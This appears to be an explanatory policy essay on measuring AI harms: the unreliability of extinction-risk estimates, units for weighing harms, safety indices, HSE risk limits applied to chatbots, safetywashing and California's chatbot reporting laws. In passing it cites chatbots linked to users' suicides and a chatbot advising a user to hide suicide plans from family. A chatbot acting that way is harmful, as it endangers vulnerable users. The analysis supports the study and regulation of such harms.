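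AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction rest on personal judgement, which is too weak a basis for policies that restrict people's freedom. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' accidents, but nothing sufficiently similar to AI-caused extinction has happened. Astronomers can calculate much of the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI.

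Calculation can sometimes rule out an extreme risk in advance. In 1942, scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that the scientists calculated how fast the air would lose energy and found that the reaction couldn't sustain itself. Nobody knows how to do an equivalent calculation for AI, so the example supports demanding evidence but doesn't show that the risk from AI is small.

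The estimates also vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a "skeptical" group at 0.12%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who concludes from a similar spread that "we are clueless".

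Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?* accepts that these percentages express personal confidence rather than odds like a lottery's, but argues that even a tiny chance of extinction is worth discussing. Lidovky.cz's *Čtvrtstoletí od 11. září znásobuje teroristickou hrozbu umělá inteligence* recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's 1962 warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A government that ignores a risk because nobody can estimate it in practice treats its probability as close to zero.

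Suppose a $1 billion safety programme would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. On expected cost alone, the programme is worthwhile if the probability of the disaster is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the probability were lower, unless it doubts that the programme would work or has some other objection.

This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't make anyone's p(doom) more accurate. A $500 billion restriction on AI with the same effect would break even at a probability of 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%, with a quarter at 1% or below and a quarter at 25% or above. Almost all of them could support the $1 billion programme without agreeing on a number, but the case for the $500 billion restriction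 depends on whose estimate is right.

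## Weighing harms together and setting a standard of "safe"

Even a government that knew exactly how much harm each policy would prevent would have to compare different kinds of harm. Suppose it can afford to prevent only one of these next year:

- 10 deaths of young adults who would each have lived another 60 years
- a mild sleep disorder that affects 100,000 people for six months each
- $50 million of fraud, from 10,000 victims who lose $5,000 each.

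To decide which is worst, the government needs a common unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer.

### Four units, four rankings

The simplest unit is deaths, but epidemiologists often prefer the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost through death or illness. They multiply each year of illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). With a weight of 0.02, the sleep disorder accounts for 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1,000 DALYs. The deaths account for 10 × 60 = 600, and the fraud adds none.

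Economists can put a price on a risk by asking what people would pay to avoid it. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Suppose people would also pay $300 each to avoid the sleep disorder.

A life-satisfaction year is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If the people who died would have rated their lives at 7, their deaths removed 10 × 60 × 7 = 4,200 life-satisfaction years. Suppose the sleep disorder lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points while it lasts, and the fraud lowers it by 0.6 points for a year.

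| Unit | Deaths | Sleep disorder | Fraud | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 0 | 0 | Deaths |
| DALYs | 600 | 1,000 | 0 | Sleep disorder |
| Money | $100 million | $30 million | $50 million | Deaths |
| Life-satisfaction years | 4,200 | 5,000 | 6,000 | Fraud |

Each of the three harms is the worst when measured in at least one of the units. The rankings also depend on the weights chosen. If the weight for the sleep disorder were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the deaths would be worse in DALYs too, and it would be hard to prove either weight wrong.

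### What the units leave out

A count of deaths leaves out nonfatal harms and treats a death at 15 the same as one at 90. DALYs take age into account but give no weight to stolen money, lost privacy or unfair treatment, unless these make someone ill. Prices based on what people would pay to avoid a harm can make a harm to rich people look worse than the same harm to poor people, though a government can avoid this by using one value for everybody.

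Life satisfaction covers more kinds of harm, but only if the victims feel them. A woman who never learns that a hiring tool unfairly rejected her, or that someone made a fake nude image of her, may rate her life as highly as before. Most people would still say that whoever made the image had wronged her. None of the four units directly measures a violation of rights or dignity.

Totals, like averages, do not show who bears the harm. A loss of 600 DALYs could mean that 10 young people died, or that 600,000 people each lost about nine hours of healthy life.

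Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates risks from work, has faced the same difficulty. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) notes that there were no generally agreed weights for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or for deaths from especially dreaded causes such as cancer. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends cost-benefit analysis for decisions about fatal risks, but also tells officials to find out what worries the public and why.

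Common units are most useful for narrow choices, such as which of two safeguards against suicide to fund. For wider comparisons, whoever compiles the figures should publish the original counts beside any total so that readers can apply their own weights.

### One index or several indicators

A single score is easy to report and lets readers quickly rank companies or models. But someone has to choose how much weight each harm gets, even if they choose to weight all harms equally.

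HELM Safety averages a language model's results on five benchmarks, and people commonly read that average as a measurement of the model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). A model that scores 80 on all five gets the same average as one that scores 90 on four and 40 on the fifth. If the fifth benchmark is about self-harm, a parent would want to know which of the two models a chatbot uses.

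Averaging makes most sense when the parts measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared, across 56 benchmarks, how those with the same stated subject ranked the same models. The rankings agreed fairly consistently for capabilities. For safety subjects such as refusal and bias, the correlations were often close to zero or negative, so a model near the top of one list could be near the bottom of another. This is a good reason not to average the safety benchmarks, but it doesn't prove that they are bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated problems.

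The same problem affects indices of companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and three companies failed.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
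|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Meta came fourth overall, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms. Someone who mainly cares about people AI is hurting today would therefore rank these three companies differently. Giving existential safety half the total weight would lower Anthropic's grade to about a C, though the company would still come first.

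The index mostly measures inputs, along with some published tests of models. Even the "current harms" grade rates a company's conduct, not the number of people its products have hurt. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely models perform in use. The reviewers also criticised four companies for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development, but a broken pledge may not change the number of injuries for years, if at all.

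Separate indicators keep these differences visible, but they let each company advertise whichever one makes it look best. A regulator can limit this by choosing a short list of indicators in advance and setting a minimum score for each, so that a very high score on fraud prevention can't make up for a very low one on self-harm prevention.

### Measuring well-being

Two existing frameworks use separate indicators to measure people's lives directly. One is IEEE 7010-2020, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers meant to help developers assess how an AI system affects well-being. A team that follows it identifies the people the system could affect and asks what matters to them. The team then chooses indicators from areas such as health, work, community and life satisfaction, collects data before and after release, and uses the results to improve the system.

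The OECD's well-being framework covers whole countries. It has eleven dimensions of current life, including income, housing, safety and social connections, and four kinds of resources for the future: natural, human, economic and social capital. It tracks averages, gaps between groups and the share of people who fall below a minimum.

| Framework | Level of measurement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
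| IEEE 7010-2020 | Outcomes for people affected by one system | The developer chooses the indicators, and there is no pass mark |
| OECD well-being framework | Outcomes for a whole population | It doesn't show which changes AI caused |
| AI Safety Index | Mostly inputs, with some tests of models | A good grade doesn't show that fewer people get hurt |

The two well-being frameworks would work better together. Every six months, a company that makes a companion chatbot could ask its users the loneliness questions used in national surveys. If loneliness rose by 10% among users and 2% nationally, the company would have a reason to investigate, but it would need a fair comparison group before it could blame the chatbot.

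### Whether lives saved cancel lives lost

Well-being frameworks can also show benefits, which raises the question of whether a benefit to one person can cancel a harm to another. HSE gives the example of electricity, which kills people every year but saves many more through heating, lighting and life-support machines. Few people would ban it, even though it saves different people from the ones it kills.

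The usual defence of this kind of trade is that everyone's risk falls. If driverless cars cut each resident's yearly chance of dying on the road from 10 to 3 in 100,000, everyone has good reason beforehand to want them, including the people who later die in one. This defence fails when the risk rises for some people.

Suppose hospitals use AI to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. It works well for patients who speak the main local language and badly for the rest:

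| Patients | Number | Deaths from delays before AI | Deaths from delays with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak the main language | 900,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Speak another language | 100,000 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 110 | 85 |

The system saves 25 lives overall, but patients who speak another language are two and a half times as likely to die from a delay. They could reasonably reject this trade-off. The hospitals could also keep the old procedure for these patients, which would lower the total to 70 deaths. A report that gave only the net figure would hide both the unfairness and the easy improvement.

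Benefits can therefore justify only those harms that nobody can remove without losing the benefits. A chatbot can talk thousands of people out of suicide without telling anyone else to hide their suicide plans from their family, so the lives it saves don't justify that advice. Even when a harm is unavoidable, the people who benefit can owe the victims compensation.

### How HSE limits fatal risks

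Regulators of other dangerous activities have had to decide how much risk to allow. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks into three regions, an approach that grew out of work on nuclear power in the 1980s and 1990s. It regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits and others as broadly acceptable. Those in between are tolerable only if the people responsible have made them as low as reasonably practicable.

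| Type of risk | Yearly probability | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's death | Above 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable, with rare exceptions |
| Death of a member of the public who bears the risk for society's benefit | Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable |
| Death of a worker or member of the public | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |
| An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Above 1 in 5,000 | Intolerable |

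In the middle region, HSE deliberately favours safety over cost. Suppose a safeguard would cost $80 million and prevent five deaths each year, and the government values preventing each death at $10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard because its benefit is only $50 million. But if HSE considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit (a factor invented for this example), the company has to pay up to $150 million, so it must adopt the safeguard.

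The limits combine three ways of thinking about risk. The upper limits protect each individual regardless of the benefits to others. The cost test is meant to get the most safety for the money. HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice, whatever their own risk estimates. HSE accepts that each approach often works well on its own, but argues that none suits every situation. For example, demanding the best available technology everywhere would require furniture makers to keep their factories as clean as those that make medicines.

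None of the limits came purely from science. HSE based its limit for accidents that kill 50 people on the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers had judged the remaining risk there just tolerable after Parliament discussed the reports and the companies made improvements.

The limits seldom force anyone to act, because most industries are much safer than the limits require. British construction workers had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000. The public's risk from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is in the broadly acceptable region. Despite this low average, HSE took action against landlords who avoided cheap safety checks, because they were putting their tenants, often young people, in danger.

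### What carries over to a chatbot

HSE's numbers don't work well for a product with a billion users. If a chatbot gave each of them a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, HSE's limit for the public, it would kill 100,000 people a year, more than the roughly 90,000 suicides expected among a billion people anyway. Even at one in a million, it would kill 1,000. HSE notes that the total across a population can be unacceptable even when each person's risk is low. A standard for chatbots would therefore need to limit total deaths as well as individual risk.

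The average can also hide a very high risk to a few people. If those 1,000 deaths were all among a million especially vulnerable users, each of those users would have a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's limit for the public. HSE deals with this by assessing the risk to hypothetical people in specific situations, such as the person most exposed to a hazard. For a chatbot, one such person could be a depressed 15-year-old who talks to it for four hours every night.

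The limit for large accidents is also hard to apply. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster of roughly this size by the end of 2050, which works out at about 4% a year, or 200 times HSE's limit. But HSE's limit is for one industrial site, while the forecast covers every AI system in the world. Two hundred chemical plants that each just met the limit would also have a combined risk of about 4% a year. Governments would have to decide whether the limit applies to one model, one company or the whole industry.

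HSE also expects companies to consider only the hazards they could reasonably foresee, which is a problem for a system that people use in ways nobody planned. Incident records help, because a harm becomes foreseeable once it has been widely reported. For instance, now that bereaved families have sued over users' suicides, no chatbot company can plausibly say that it could not foresee one.

The original nuclear document, available from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that different industries may need different limits. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, says that engineers also misuse the existing limits.

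The structure carries over better than the numbers. A standard for a chatbot could have four parts:

1. A maximum risk of death for the most vulnerable group of users.
2. A maximum number of deaths a year, across all users.
3. A duty to adopt every further safeguard whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents.
4. Separate minimum standards for harms such as discrimination, which companies can't offset with lives saved.

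Elected governments should choose the numbers, since the choice depends on how much risk people will accept in exchange for the benefits. Nobody can yet check the first two limits for suicide, because there is no reliable estimate of how many suicides chatbots cause or prevent. Until there is one, good practice matters most, because regulators can enforce it without knowing the size of the risk. Regulators can also treat children differently. British law, for example, bans under-18s and women who could become pregnant from some lead work that other adults may do.

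### When a metric becomes a target

When bonuses or fines depend on a number, people have a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it measures. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

The simplest way to lower a harm figure is to report less harm. Suppose AI errors injure 100 patients at a hospital in one year, and staff report 40 of the injuries. The hospital then offers managers a bonus for reducing reported errors. The next year 110 patients are injured but staff report only 20 of the injuries, so the official figure halves even though injuries rose by 10%.

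A company can also choose a favourable denominator without hiding a single case:

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays caused by a chatbot | 500 | 750 | up 50% |
| Stays per million users | 5 | 6.25 | up 25% |
| Stays per billion messages | 10 | 7.5 | down 25% |

All three rows are correct. The company would probably advertise the third, because the number of messages grew faster than the number of users or injuries.

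Safety benchmarks can also mislead because a model may score better on them just by becoming more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened with the models of the time. They first combined each chat model's results on tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense into one capability score, using the weighted mix of results on which the models differed most. They then compared the models' capability rankings with their rankings on each safety benchmark.

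Scores on MT-Bench, which tests whether a chatbot's replies suit human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, the correlation was 62.1%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The computing power used for training predicted MT-Bench scores about as well as capability did.

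A high correlation with capability is unsurprising for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, because people prefer replies from a more capable model and neither test is mainly about harm. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks. They call it "safetywashing" when a company presents a gain in capability as progress on safety.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A more capable model may give fewer wrong doses, which helps patients whether the improvement comes from safety research or a bigger model. But the same model may also be more useful to a criminal, which the benchmark wouldn't show. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random numbers would also have one.

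Later work has found more problems:

- *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, outside regulations or social standards. 68% tested single exchanges, which can't reveal harm that builds up over a long conversation.
- *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A small improvement could therefore easily be due to chance.
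- *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) asks how far safety benchmarks for AI agents measure capability instead. It also cites a check on 12 models in which four agent-safety benchmarks agreed poorly with each other.

Each of these failures has a remedy, but none of the remedies is free:

| Failure | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or staff report fewer harms | Independent researchers compare the reports with hospital, court or insurance records | More people can see private records, and agreeing on access takes time |
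| A company changes the definition or denominator | A regulator fixes both in advance | Fixed definitions may no longer suit the product after a few years |
| A safety score mostly tracks capability | Testers publish its correlation with capability and compare equally capable models | Testing costs more, and there may be few comparable models |
| A company trains its model to pass a known test | Outside auditors use secret questions | The public can't inspect the questions, and somebody has to pay the auditors |

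Fixed definitions are probably the cheapest of these, but after any change companies would need to publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a while. Audits are expensive, but they can catch deliberate under-reporting, which a definition can't prevent.

### What California requires chatbot companies to publish

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) shows how hard it is to put a good metric into law. It applies to companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Companies must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish its details on their websites.

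From July 1, 2027, each company must also send an annual report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from it online. The report covers:

- how many times the company referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions with the user.

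The report is not allowed to include anything else, such as the number of users or what happened to them. The law also requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but it doesn't specify a method or make them publish the results.

The first item measures how often the company acted, not how many people were in danger. A total of 100,000 referrals could mean that 100,000 people each saw a hotline number once, or that 1,000 people each saw it 100 times. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times before he died. If each of those counted as a referral, he alone would have added more than 100 to the total, and the report would not show that he had died.

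The count could also reward the wrong behaviour. A company that shows a hotline number whenever someone mentions feeling sad will report a higher figure than one whose software misses half its suicidal users. If newspapers treat a high figure as a sign of a dangerous chatbot, companies will have a reason to detect fewer people in crisis.

An earlier version of the bill would have given the public more information. A California Legislature analysis lists two counts that aren't in the final law: how often the company detected suicidal thoughts in users, and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The first, combined with the referral count, would have shown roughly how often a detected crisis led to a referral. The second would have measured one aspect of the chatbot's own behaviour. In July 2025, the bill also still required regular outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee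 on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

California brought audits back in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Starting in July 2027, companies must assess risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. Companies that let children use their chatbots also need an independent audit by January 2029 and then every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

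The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), leaves SB 243's annual report unchanged. Auditors will check whether companies have suitable policies and follow them, and will describe how the companies tested their safeguards, but they don't have to count children who were harmed. The public will get only a high-level summary. The state's attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

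A June 2026 version of the bill would have let qualified researchers study anonymised, combined audit data (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The final law dropped this provision, but it does require companies to keep relevant conversations for at least three years if they know that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the chats. Those records could help a court judge a single case, but the law doesn't give researchers access to enough of them to calculate a rate.
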